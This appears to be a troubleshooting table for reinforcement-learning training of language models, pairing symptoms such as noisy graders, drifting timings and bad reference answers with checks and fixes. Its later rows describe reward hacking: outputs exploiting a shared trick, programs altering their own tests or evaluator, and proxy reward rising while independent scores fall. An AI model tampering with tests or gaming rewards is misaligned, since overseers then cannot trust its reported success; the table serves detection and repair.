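| Gradients from two halves of the rollouts disagree, although regrading gives the same rewards | Compare the cosine between halves with the correlation between gradings | More rollouts or a better baseline |
| The same output gets different rewards | Grade a sample twice | Average repeated gradings, and isolate the machine if the grader is a timer |
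| Unchanged programs become faster or slower over days | Time a fixed set of programs again | Recalibrate stored times and discard old timings |
| Training with random errors settles at a low true reward | Repeat the run with a weaker KL penalty | Tune the penalty and learning rate, or divide advantages by $J$ |
| Accuracy falls on particular prompts while others improve | Have a second grader check verdicts and reference answers for those prompts | Correct or remove the prompts |
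| Rewarded outputs share a phrase, format or trick | Add a known wrong output with that feature and look at its advantage | Repair the grader, starting with errors that recur across prompts |
| Programs alter their tests or evaluator | Check whether success survives in a separate process | Isolate the grader, and penalise flagged rollouts until it is secure |
| The proxy reward rises while an independent grader's score falls | Score outputs from several checkpoints with the independent grader | Stop earlier, refresh the reward model, or try an ensemble, gradient regularisation or trusted update directions |
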